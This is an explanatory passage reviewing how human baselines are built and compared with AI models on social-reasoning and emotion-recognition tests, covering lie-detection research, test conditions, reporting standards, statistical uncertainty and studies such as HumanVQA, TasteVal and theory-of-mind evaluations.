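Training people to look for the wrong signs doesn't help them detect lies. Brennen and Magnussen describe an experiment in which people scored below chance at detecting lies whether or not they had been trained to spot micro expressions. But a meta-analysis that Curci and colleagues cite found a medium-sized improvement from training people to attend to what a speaker says.

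### Why years of practice may teach so little

People can make the same kind of judgement thousands of times without improving if they never find out which judgements were right. Someone guessing what a colleague felt in a meeting usually has nothing to check the guess against, whereas someone learning to identify birdsong can look up and see the bird.

Bond and DePaulo mention the psychologist Paul Ekman's suggestion that people are poor at detecting lies partly because they get too little feedback on their errors. People usually report discovering a lie days, weeks or months after it was told, through physical evidence or from someone else. By then they have probably forgotten how the liar looked and sounded. A police officer may never learn whether a suspect was lying.

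Prisoners may be an exception. According to *Emotional Intelligence and Mismatching Expressive and Verbal Messages*, students, customs officers, detectives and prison guards hold the same mistaken beliefs about signs of lying, while prisoners apparently have the most accurate beliefs because their success depends on detecting deceit. Presumably they find out quickly and painfully when they have trusted the wrong person. However, this evidence is only about their beliefs, and they might still do badly on an actual test.

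Therapists get more feedback than police officers in one respect, because they can ask clients what they feel, but the answer may not show whether the therapist read the client correctly. Suppose a client goes quiet after her therapist announces a holiday, and he suspects that she feels abandoned. If he asks and she says she's just tired, that may be true, or she may not want to seem needy. If she agrees with him, she may only be polite. If she stops coming, he'll probably never hear why.

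Supervision only partly solves this. The Stockholm trainees met with supervisors every week to discuss recordings of their client sessions, but supervisors also have to guess what the client feels. A trainee who learns to agree with the supervisor may become more accurate or may only pick up the supervisor's habits. Expert scoring has the same problem. Clients could give better feedback by commenting on the recordings, as the targets do in Ickes's procedure.

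Lack of feedback fits the results, but none of these studies measured how often clinicians find out whether they were right. It also wouldn't explain why the undergraduates in Stockholm improved without any special feedback that the researchers knew of.

### Selection, training and knowledge of a setting

Suppose counsellors beat office workers by eight points on a test of reading emotions. The training may have produced the difference. It could also be a selection effect, meaning the counsellors were already eight points ahead when they applied, either because the course picked people with this talent or because such people are drawn to the work. Or the counsellors might score higher because they know the setting the test uses, for example if its items come from counselling sessions. In that case, they might lose their lead on a test about arguments between neighbours.

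The trainees' early lead in Stockholm looks like a selection effect, since they had it before they began treating patients. Swedish clinical psychology courses admit students on grades and other academic merits, not on their ability to read faces or voices, but the trainees may have chosen the profession because they were already interested in other people's feelings. Earlier study or practice with similar tests could also explain some of the lead, since the trainees were three years into a five-year course and had probably taken part in more psychology experiments than the controls.

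Entry requirements vary between countries, so a British and a Swedish psychologist can hold the same qualification after being selected in quite different ways. Rogoff and his co-authors report that selectors for clinical psychology courses in Britain consider applicants' ability to empathise with a wide range of clients and to reflect on themselves. Neither country's selection process tests how accurately applicants read others, and an applicant can seem empathic at an interview without reading people well.

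To separate the effects of training from those of selection, researchers need to test people before and after training, alongside a comparison group. The two Stockholm studies did this, and their results suggest that short, targeted practice can improve emotion recognition but that ordinary therapy training doesn't necessarily do so. The studies covered only two types of therapy taught at one university, and longer or more emotion-focused programmes might do better.

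Knowledge of a setting is harder to separate from general skill, because most studies use only one type of material. The therapists who did well on the recorded session might also be good at reading strangers, or they might only know how clients behave. Testing the same people on material from inside and outside their work would help. The computer training is weak evidence that gains can be limited to one type of material, since it improved trainees' performance with actors but not on the medical test.

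### A title, a career and a score

A job title alone doesn't justify calling a group "experts" at reading people, because the studies often failed to find that professionals were better at it. A title does show what someone has studied and which situations they probably know. It's reasonable to expect a counsellor to understand how a counselling session works, and the trainees' early lead suggests that therapists may be somewhat better than average at hearing emotion in a voice. Therapists with the same title also differ in skill. Döllinger and colleagues cite research in which therapists who were better at recognising emotions had better results with their clients.

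People learn from years of practice only if the work gives them something to learn from. Among the Dutch officers, those with longer service had slightly more correct beliefs about lying, but the correlation was only 0.21, so length of service explained less than 5% of the variation in those beliefs. Longer-serving officers also rated themselves as better lie detectors, with the same correlation of 0.21.

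A test score is the best evidence that someone is good at a task, but one high score can be luck. If 1,000 people guess their way through a ten-item test of truths and lies, about 11 of them will get at least nine right. Some studies identified Secret Service agents and a few other groups as unusually good at detecting lies, but Cash and colleagues note that critics dismissed these findings as a statistical fluke. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* summarises a meta-analysis of 247 samples, which estimated the reliability of people's scores at only 0.13, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

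Testing people twice can show whether a high score was more than luck. Another researcher named Bond showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by people on parole, and identified two exceptional judges, both correctional officers. They were more than 80% accurate in the first round of tests and 90% in the second. Their job title alone would not have identified them, since many of their colleagues shared it. Their scores establish expertise only with statements like those in the tests. Correctional officers spend their days listening to offenders, and they might be no better than anyone else at judging a nervous job applicant.

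Emotion recognition scores are more stable. In Stockholm, people's scores on the main test correlated at 0.58 across a year and a half, so someone who did well the first time would probably do well again. Researchers who want an expert group for a benchmark could therefore choose people by their scores on similar material, then test them on new items. This wouldn't show whether their skill came from training, but researchers don't need to know that to set an expert ceiling.

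## How people are recruited, tested and counted

Even a well-chosen group of people can score very differently depending on how researchers run the test. Someone allowed to replay a clip will catch more than someone who sees it once, and a participant who wants to finish quickly may hardly watch it.

Most published baselines give too little detail to judge this. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a person or model answers questions about a picture. They found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and her co-authors point out that the human studies may still have been careful, even where the reports leave out these details.

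### From sign-up to final sample

Kang and her co-authors then collected their own baseline and documented each step. For their main study they used Prolific, the recruitment website that BigToM's researchers also used, and accepted only people who lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and had a computer. Of the 188 people who passed this screening, 25 couldn't match a box on the screen to a credit card, a step meant to show everyone the pictures at the same size. Ten others declined to take part or reported a vision problem. The researchers rejected 33 more for not finishing within 140 minutes and set aside 20 from a pilot study. That left 100, whom they paid $14 an hour.

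Each of these steps affects whose performance the final score measures. A time limit removes people who gave up, but it may also remove slow, careful ones. Language screening probably matters more for a test of reading mental states than for questions about objects in a picture. If the options include "resentful" and "irritated", a participant who is still learning English could read a face correctly and choose the wrong word.

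Attention checks are easy questions that catch people who aren't reading. Each participant in the main study had eight, and 84 of the 100 passed them all, while the rest failed one or two. Careless answers can lower a baseline. On a four-option test where attentive people average 80%, the overall average drops to 74.5% if one participant in ten guesses every answer.

In a follow-up study, the researchers excluded one of 34 participants. That person typically answered within 0.1 seconds and scored 30%, where guessing would give about 25%. Answering too fast is a safer reason to exclude someone than a low score, because excluding low scorers automatically raises the human average, and some attentive people are bad at reading others.

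Expert baselines take more effort to collect. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and models plan and interpret experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to the eight tasks, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. People and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours in total, and gave their instructions to the same AI coding agent. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours. At $119 an hour plus computing costs, a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

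Even these experts had some trouble with the format. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposed experiments per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, which suggests that they were learning to meet the monitor's requirements. Rejections used no computing time, so they may not have affected the scores much. Counsellors taking an online test could also lose points because the format is unfamiliar, and a few unscored practice items would be an easy remedy.

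Jaffe and Sherburn also banned the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Written social tests need a similar rule, because a participant can paste a false-belief story into a chatbot in seconds, and the human baseline would then include the model's answers.

### The same questions under four conditions

HumanVQA is a controlled test of how much the procedure matters. It covers general visual questions, such as where an object is or whether a caption fits a picture, not mental states. The researchers took 960 items from ten existing question sets and reduced each to two answer options, so chance level was 50%. They collected 35,136 answers from 153 people, with 100 in the main online study, 20 in a laboratory and 33 in a follow-up.

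The picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as the participant wanted. The question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it. Every item appeared in all four combinations of these timings, but each participant saw a given item in only one. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 tested models scored above the human average.

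| Condition | Picture shown for | Question shown | Human accuracy | Models above people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited time | After the picture | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | Unlimited time | Before and after | 81.0% | 6 |

Human accuracy differed by 14 points between the glimpse and guided search (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 15.6), and by 24 points on one benchmark, RealWorldQA. Knowing the question in advance raised accuracy by 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but by only 1.8 points when they had a glimpse.

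Seven models were therefore "above human" or "below human" depending on a detail that benchmark reports rarely mention. The detail matters most when human and model scores are close. It did not change the result for the strongest model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition.

People did best under guided search, but their scores there aren't a human ceiling. On V\*, a benchmark that often asks about small details in large pictures, they averaged 60.6% under guided search, while the benchmark's original report gives a human score of 98.95%. The two studies used different sets of items and answer formats, but a likely reason for much of the gap is that Kang and her co-authors didn't let people zoom in. Some details may have been too small to see on the screen, in which case the 60.6% is a poor measure of people's ability to find things.

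The researchers also asked 12 models to predict how a person would answer in each condition, for example after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy varied by at most three points between conditions, compared with 14 for people, so their predictions could not replace testing human participants.

The 14-point figure can't be carried over to tests of emotions or intentions, because HumanVQA used still pictures and nobody has shown that extra time helps people as much in judging a hesitant voice as in examining a picture of a cluttered street. But anyone testing people on video clips still has to decide whether to show the question first and whether to allow replays. People should be able to replay a clip if they are being compared with a model that can process all of it at length, though a single viewing is more realistic if the claim is about how well people read each other in conversation.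 Tests of micro expressions, like the one the Stockholm trainees took, measure how well people read an expression they see only briefly, so unlimited viewing would change what is being tested.

### Giving people and models the same test

People and models should also have the same answer options. In their follow-up study, Kang and her co-authors restored the original options to 192 items, four per item on average. Human accuracy under guided search fell from 73.6% with two options to 57.8% with the original set. Most of the drop came from fewer lucky guesses. Corrected for chance, the figures are about 47% and 44%. If a model had taken the two-option version and people the original one, the format alone would have given the model a lead of many points.

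A fair comparison on a social test often depends most on whether the model received the same sights and sounds as the people. The Stockholm trainees did much better with sound and picture than with sound alone. If they had taken the full version and the model had received only the sound, part of any lead they had would have come from the model's missing picture. The model can also have the advantage, for example if it gets a clean transcript with every speaker labelled while people have to make out mumbled speech.

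A comparison can be useful even when the model and the people get different inputs. Someone choosing a system for a text-only helpline may want to know whether a model reading transcripts does as well as a counsellor on the phone. But because the counsellor also hears the caller's voice, the result can't show which of them is better at inferring mental states from the same evidence.

### What a report should state

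*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most specific reporting rules for human baselines among the works discussed here, and they would work equally well for social tests. A report should state the experts' qualifications, how many people took part, and how the researchers recruited them, including any likely bias, such as taking every expert from one research group. It should give the human scores with a measure of uncertainty and disclose any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. It should also state how much time people had and how much they used, what resources they could consult, and what reward they had for trying hard.

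The standard requires all this in the report on the model, even when the human scores come from another publication. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. When new models are compared only with earlier ones, each may look like a small improvement while nobody notices how high absolute performance has become.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied these rules to reports on three models from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three.

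One of those six comparisons also shows why a report should mention differences in format. On a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to each question, while the model had to choose only one, which is easier. The easier format also hid a real difference between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3. Both scored 59% when they had to choose one answer, but when they had to find all the correct ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

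A report on a social test could meet most of these rules in a short paragraph, for example by stating that 12 licensed counsellors from two clinics each answered the same 100 items, could replay every clip with sound, had no time limit and took a median of 25 seconds per item. It would also help to state whether the participants share a first language and culture with the people in the clips, and whether they trained with the reference work that the answer key is based on.

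These rules cover disclosure, so a report can follow all of them and still describe a poor baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that poorly motivated participants lower the human score artificially, which could make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of reading mental states, the same mistake would make the model look more perceptive than it is.

### Uncertainty about items and about people

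A standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if researchers repeated the test with a new sample. For a proportion p of correct answers on n independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

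The formula treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's exact items from accuracy on the wider range of similar items. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's items even when the evidence is too weak to say which would do better on similar ones. Most people who read that a model "recognises emotions better than counsellors" will take it as a claim about emotions in general, not about 50 particular clips.

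More raters can't make up for a small number of items. Miller shows this by dividing the uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the average score = (B + W / K) / n

Here B is how much the items differ in difficulty, W is how much single answers to the same item vary, and K is the number of independent answers per item. The standard error is the square root of the result. A larger K shrinks only the part that comes from W. Miller derived this for a model that answers each question several times, but it also works for people if every answer comes from a different, randomly chosen person. In his worked example, difficulty is spread evenly, from items that nobody gets right to items that everybody does. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, which gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

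| Answers per item | 50 items | 200 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 | 2.0 |

A single answer to each of 200 items gives a more precise estimate than 100 answers to each of 50 items, even though the second design collects 5,000 answers. Researchers will be tempted to use few clips and many raters when clips are expensive to film and raters are cheap to hire.

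The same few people usually answer every item, and they differ in skill. Suppose five counsellors each answer the same 100 items and score 70%, 76%, 80%, 84% and 90%. The spread of their scores gives a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval for the average counsellor of about 71% to 89%. Treating their 500 answers as independent would understate the standard error, at 1.8 points. The interval covers only uncertainty about counsellors, because it treats the 100 items as fixed.

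Items can be related too. If a test asks five questions about each of 20 clips, a viewer who misunderstands one clip may get all five wrong, so the test provides less information than 100 unrelated items would. Miller found that allowing for such groups raised the standard error on one reading test from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

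The usual formula also fails on very short tests. It gives an expert who scores 20 out of 20 a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the expert would make no mistakes on further items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which still gives reasonable results near 0% and 100%. For a perfect score on 20 items, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

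### Average, majority or best person

Researchers can turn the same set of human answers into different baselines. The average score describes a typical participant. A majority baseline takes the most popular answer to each item and scores those answers as if one person had given them all. A best-person baseline uses only the highest individual score.

If five people each have a 70% chance of being right on a two-option item, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

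10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

The majority answer would therefore be correct about 84% of the time, even though none of the five people had improved at the task. A model that scored 78% would be eight points above the average person and six points below the majority.

That gain depends on people making different mistakes. The table shows what happens when some items mislead most people, as the recording of Ilse did.

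| Two-option items | Average person | Majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of people are right on every item | 70% | 84% |
| 95% are right on half the items, 45% on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| 30% are right on every item | 30% | 16% |

In the middle row, voting corrects the few mistakes on the easy items but adds mistakes on the misleading ones, which cancels the gain. On items like Ilse's, the majority answer is less accurate than its members are on average. A majority baseline is also close to circular when the answer key comes from consensus scoring, because a small group's vote is then used to predict a larger group's vote.

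The rules for counting votes also affect human scores. For some analyses, Kang and her co-authors used the majority answer of four to nine people per item. The vote was tied in about 6% of cases, and the team counted every tie as correct, which slightly favoured people.

A best-person baseline uses the highest score in a group, which may be partly luck, as with the apparently gifted lie detectors. Suppose 20 people would each average 70% in the long run. On a 50-item test, the top scorer will typically get about 82%, and larger groups tend to produce higher top scores. Researchers can again correct for this by testing the top scorer on new items, such as a half of the test they held back.

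TasteVal uses a version of the best-person baseline. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt as the human score. A model's score was the average of six attempts. This favors the experts, because only their score is based on the best attempt. Opus 5.5 still did better on average, scoring 1.14 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.31) on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1.

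TasteVal's careful recruitment, paid preparation and equal limits would all suit a test for counsellors. But taking the best attempt at each task, as TasteVal does, would inflate the human baseline on multiple-choice items, because people can get them right by guessing. TasteVal's own tasks take days and have no list of options to guess from. If researchers counted a four-option item as solved whenever at least one of five people got it right, five people guessing without having watched the clips would set a human baseline of about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵).

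The average human score, reported with the range of individual scores, is the best default for comparing a model with people. A retested top scorer is more convincing evidence that the items can be solved. A majority-vote baseline makes sense when the alternative to the model is a panel, such as several clinicians reviewing a recording together. The model's answer should then also be decided by a vote over several attempts.

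### Comparing answers on identical items

Suppose a model scores 78% on 200 items and the majority answer of a group of people scores 72% on the same items. These overall scores don't show which items each got right. Because both answered the same items, researchers can compare the results item by item, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference.

| | People right | People wrong |
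| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 134 | 22 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 34 |

The scores differ by six points, with a standard error of 4.3 if they are treated as results from two separate tests. The 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 14.5 points, so the model's lead could easily be chance. But most of that uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the 200 items, which affected both sides. A paired comparison scores each item as 1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the people were, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is still six points, but the standard error falls to 2.8 and the interval narrows to between 0.5 and 11.5. This interval excludes zero, so the paired comparison favours the model, at least against this particular group.

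Miller explains that pairing human and model results item by item gives a more precise comparison whenever both tend to find the same items hard. Pairing requires the human answers to every item, so it is impossible when a benchmark publishes only an overall human score, such as 72%. Kang and colleagues plan to release all their participants' answers partly for this reason.

The item-by-item results can be more informative than the size of the gap. In HumanVQA, every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most people missed under guided search, including models that scored far below people overall. Among the stronger models that read the question and picture together, about three quarters of these items came from three of the ten benchmarks, including V\*, which involves tiny details. On a social test, a similar pattern could show that a model's lead comes from one type of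 clip, or from a few items with a doubtful answer key.

The correction for chance can also use the human score in place of a perfect one. It then gives the model's score as a share of the distance between chance and people:

share of the distance covered = (model − chance) / (human − chance)

If chance is 25%, people score 85% and a model scores 70%, the model has covered 45 of the 60 points between chance and the human score, or 75%, which leaves a gap of 25%. TasteVal's scale works the same way, running from the weak solution to the best expert attempt.

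The share of the distance from chance to the human score that a model covers depends on every choice that went into that score. In HumanVQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 72.4%, which covered 72% of the distance from chance to the score of people under guided search, and 133% of the distance to the score of people who had only a glimpse. The measure also becomes unstable when people barely beat chance. People detect lies with about 54% accuracy when guessing would give 50%, so a model that scored 58% would cover 200% of the distance while getting 42% of its answers wrong.

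## Written tests on which models match or beat people

On a written test, people and models can read the same words, so neither has the advantage of better sound or pictures. Models have matched or beaten people on several such tests, but mostly in studies of systems from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. In nearly all of these studies, the human baseline comes from non-experts. One study compared models with students who had some professional training.

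### Five tests and about 50 people each

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave three models five tests that psychologists use with people. The tests cover false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", in which the reader explains why a character says something misleading or untrue. Of the 1,907 human participants mentioned in the abstract, 250 took these tests, about 50 per test, and the other 1,657 each answered one item in follow-up experiments. Each model took every test 15 times, in separate chats.

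GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, beat people on irony, hints and strange stories. People and models were all close to perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people on faux pas. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on the other tests, beat people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The scored question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. Although GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, it tended to answer that the story doesn't make clear what Lisa knew, which is literally true but scored zero. Of 349 responses from the GPT models, only two stated that the speaker knew.

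The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right. They concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference but didn't give it as a definite answer, possibly because OpenAI had trained it not to make things up.

LLaMA2's success came from a bias towards answering "no". That is the correct answer to the key question in every faux pas story, so a model that always assumes ignorance gets full marks. GPT-3 similarly reached chance level on EPITOME by always answering "yes". To check for this bias, Strachan and his co-authors wrote new stories in three versions. In the first, the speaker seems not to know; in the second, the remark gives no clue; and in the third, it implies that the speaker does know. For example, "I preferred your old ones" would imply that Lisa knew. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit all three versions.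 LLaMA2 answered the second and third versions in much the same way, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, whether or not there was one.

The original faux pas test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-4 still differed from people in one respect. When the story gave no clue, it declined to choose in 42 of 90 responses (47%), while people declined in 28 of 303 (9%).

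### One vote per statement

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) has the largest human sample. It covers beliefs about beliefs. The "order" of a statement is the number of mental states a reader must track, counting the reader's own. "Ana hopes Ben thinks Carla wants Dev to believe that Ed is angry" is sixth-order because it involves five characters' mental states and the reader's.

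The researchers wrote seven short stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states, from second to sixth order, and ten about facts. They collected 29,259 answers from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. The paper came out in January 2026, but the researchers tested the Google models in February 2023 and the OpenAI models about a year later.

On the statements about mental states, people scored 90%, GPT-4 scored 89% and Google's Flan-PaLM scored 84%. The "adult human performance" in the paper's title refers to this 90%, which is the score of the majority's answers. Models gave one answer per statement, so Street and her co-authors also reduced the human answers to one, using the answer that more than half of the people chose. About 52 people answered each statement in each version of the test. A statement that 51% of them got right counts the same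 as one that everybody got right, so the average person could have scored anything from about 45% to 95%.

The abstract also states that GPT-4 exceeds adults on sixth-order statements, where it scored 93% and people scored 82%. That is 52 correct answers against 46, out of 56, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. The 56 answers come from only 14 statements, each used under four conditions, so two statements could account for the whole lead. On fifth-order statements, people did better than GPT-4, by 98% to 82%, and that difference was significant.

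Some people had to answer from memory after the story had left the screen, whereas the models always received the story and the statement together. This favoured the models, but it probably mattered little, because Street and colleagues found that keeping the story visible made no significant difference to people's scores.

### Knowing what to do

Other studies test judgments about what someone should do in a difficult situation, which requires more than inferring mental states. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a German test of teamwork with 12 situations. For each situation, test-takers pick the best and the worst of four options. In one, two colleagues argue about how to handle a shared task, and the options include asking an uninvolved team member to mediate and insisting on one's own solution.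 Test-takers gain a point for each correct choice and lose one each time they pick the worst option as the best or the best as the worst, so scores run from −24 to 24, and guessing gives 0 on average.

The human sample was 276 applicants for pilot training, mostly men, with an average age of 21.5. They aren't typical of the population, but they are a demanding non-expert baseline because they took the test as part of a real selection procedure and similar applicants tend to do well on such tests. The applicants averaged 14.2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten runs, and Microsoft Copilot and You.com's assistant also beat the applicants. ChatGPT (14.5) and Google's Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the applicants.

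The answer key came from 109 consultants in team development, who had almost 16 years' experience on average. The study compares the models only with the applicants, so it doesn't show how a typical consultant would have scored against the panel's key.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, reported a wider gap. Six models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81% on five tests, compared with 56% for people. The researchers took the human figure from the test developers' original validation studies, whose participants were mostly students in Australia and students and staff at a university.

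The researchers tested 467 new people from Britain and the United States for another part of the project. These people averaged 62% on the original tests, two of which they took in shortened form. The table compares the two human samples with the models.

| Test | What it asks | People, original studies | People, new sample | Six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEU | Which emotion is this person feeling? | 60% | 63% (short form) | 78% |
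| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions is this person feeling? | 67% | 68% | 85% |
| STEM | What would be the most effective action? | 52% | 69% (short form) | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | What would you think? | 56% | 54% | 86% |
| GECo Management | What would you do? | 45% | 54% | 75% |

Only the first two tests measure mental-state inference. The models led the original samples by 18 points on each of these and by 26 to 30 points on the other three, so the 25-point average overstates their lead in working out what someone feels.

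The two GECo tests may also have put people at a disadvantage. One item describes a boss who complains about neglected work just after you have finished a big project. People choose which two of four thoughts they would have, such as blaming themselves or remembering the client's praise. Someone who truthfully answers that they would blame themselves loses credit, even if they know it doesn't help. Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. If the models answered on that basis, the tests compared their knowledge of which thoughts help with people's habits.

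People's 56% score on GECo Regulation is only slightly above chance. Two of the four options are right and each earns half a point, so random guessing gives 50%. People covered 12% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while the models covered 72%.

### GPT-4 and the 180 students

Sufyan, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and social intelligence*, compared three chatbots with 180 male students of counselling psychology at King Khalid University in Saudi Arabia, 72 of them taking a bachelor's degree and 108 a doctorate. The abstract calls these students "psychologists" and states that ChatGPT-4 "exceeded 100% of all the psychologists". Sufyan and his co-authors acknowledge that they couldn't recruit enough psychologists and that the students don't represent the country's psychotherapists. The group can fairly be called a trainee baseline, although the doctoral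 students had an average age of about 40 and some may have had years of practice. The article doesn't report their experience.

The test was an Arabic scale that Sufyan developed for his 1998 doctoral thesis. It has 41 true-or-false items on judging human behaviour and 23 four-option items on how to act in social situations. The article doesn't print any of the items, so readers can't tell how many require inferring what a particular person thinks or feels and how many ask about people in general. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 26 of the 64 right.

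| Test-taker | Score out of 64 |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 26 |
| Bachelor's students, average | 39.2 |
| Google Bard | 40 |
| Doctoral students, average | 46.7 |
| Bing | 48 |
| Doctoral student at the 90th percentile | 54 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 59 |

Each chatbot took the test once, on 1 August 2023. Sufyan and colleagues compared each chatbot's score with those of a group of students using a one-sample t-test, which treats the chatbot's score as a fixed number and is used to check whether the students' average differs from it. A larger group of students gives a more precise estimate of the average, so a smaller difference counts as significant.

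Bing's result shows why this test is unsuitable for deciding whether a model is better than psychologists. Bing's score of 48 is significantly above the doctoral students' average (t = 2.2), but 48 was also their median, so at least half of them scored 48 or higher. By the same test, each of those students would also be significantly above the doctoral students' average.

A score's position among individual scores is more informative than its distance from the average alone. ChatGPT-4's score of 59, a strong result for a chatbot in 2023, was about two standard deviations above the doctoral average, and the article reports that it beat every student. If none of the 108 students reached 59, it's reasonable to conclude that no more than about 3% of similar students would.

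The model's score is uncertain too. If the 64 items are treated as a sample of all the questions the scale might have asked, the Wilson interval for 59 correct answers runs from about 53 to 62. The bottom of that range is well above the doctoral average but slightly below the 90th percentile. On a new set of similar items, ChatGPT-4 would probably still beat most, though perhaps not all, of these students.

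The doctoral students outscored the bachelor's students by 7.5 points. Their training might explain the gap, but so might their age, since they were about 18 years older, or the fact that universities had selected them twice. Some of the article's statistics are also wrong. It gives the bachelor's students' ages as 20 to 28 with a standard deviation of 7.9, which is impossible for a range that narrow. It also lists a p-value of 0.00 for the difference between Bard and the bachelor's students, although the text correctly describes that difference as not significant.

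### Had the models seen the tests before?

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the internet. If that text included a test and its answers, a model could repeat the answers without working them out. This is a risk for published tests such as the STEU and STEM, whose full item lists are available online.

The simplest way to check whether a model has memorised a test is to write new items. Strachan and colleagues did this for every published test in their set, keeping the logic of the original items but changing the content. GPT-4 did no worse on the new items. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but it had scored close to zero on the old ones, so it can hardly have memorised the answers. Street and her co-authors wrote all their stories themselves.

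Mittelstädt and colleagues chose a test whose answer key is available only on request. This mattered because Copilot, Gemini and You.com's assistant could search the web during the test. The situations were public, but the answers weren't posted online for the models to copy. Sufyan's scale comes from an unpublished thesis, so copying is unlikely there too.

The scores reported by Schlegel and colleagues also suggest that memorised answers weren't a major help to the models. The STEU and STEM items are public, but the GECo Regulation items are protected by copyright, so the researchers couldn't print them. If memorisation had helped much, the models should have done better on the public tests, but after correction for chance they scored between 71% and 73% on all three. The evidence is weak because the tests also differ in difficulty and the protected items might have leaked.

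The same team used GPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, with answers. People rated only 12% of its scenarios as very similar to an original one, and they scored about the same on the new versions (63%) as on the originals (62%). GPT-4 could evidently write plausible new questions about emotions, not just repeat old ones. But scores on some individual tests differed widely. People scored 93% on its version of the STEM, compared with 69% on the original short form, and only 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original. They also found GPT-4's version of GEMOK-Blends less clear, so some of its "correct" answers may have been wrong.

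New items rule out memorised wording but not familiarity with the type of story. A model that has read hundreds of stories about moved objects may have learned that the answer is usually the first location. Street and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Michal Kosinski cited GPT-4's success on false-belief stories to argue that the ability to attribute mental states had emerged spontaneously in language models. Tomer Ullman showed that models scored lower after small changes to such stories, such as making the container transparent so that the character can see that the object has moved.

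Strachan and colleagues tried changes like these on GPT models and confirmed that the models did poorly. They also gave the altered stories to 757 people, a step often left out of this argument, and people failed on half of the alterations too. These people may also have been following a familiar script, or they may not have thought about what a transparent box lets someone see. Either way, failing an altered story isn't enough to show that a model lacks an ability that people have.

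Outsiders usually can't check directly whether a model was trained on a test's stories, because companies don't publish their training data. Trott and colleagues give this as one reason they tested 41 open-weight models, some of which also have public training data. The stories they used were unpublished when researchers first gave them to GPT-3, but later models may have been trained on them.

### Conventional answers

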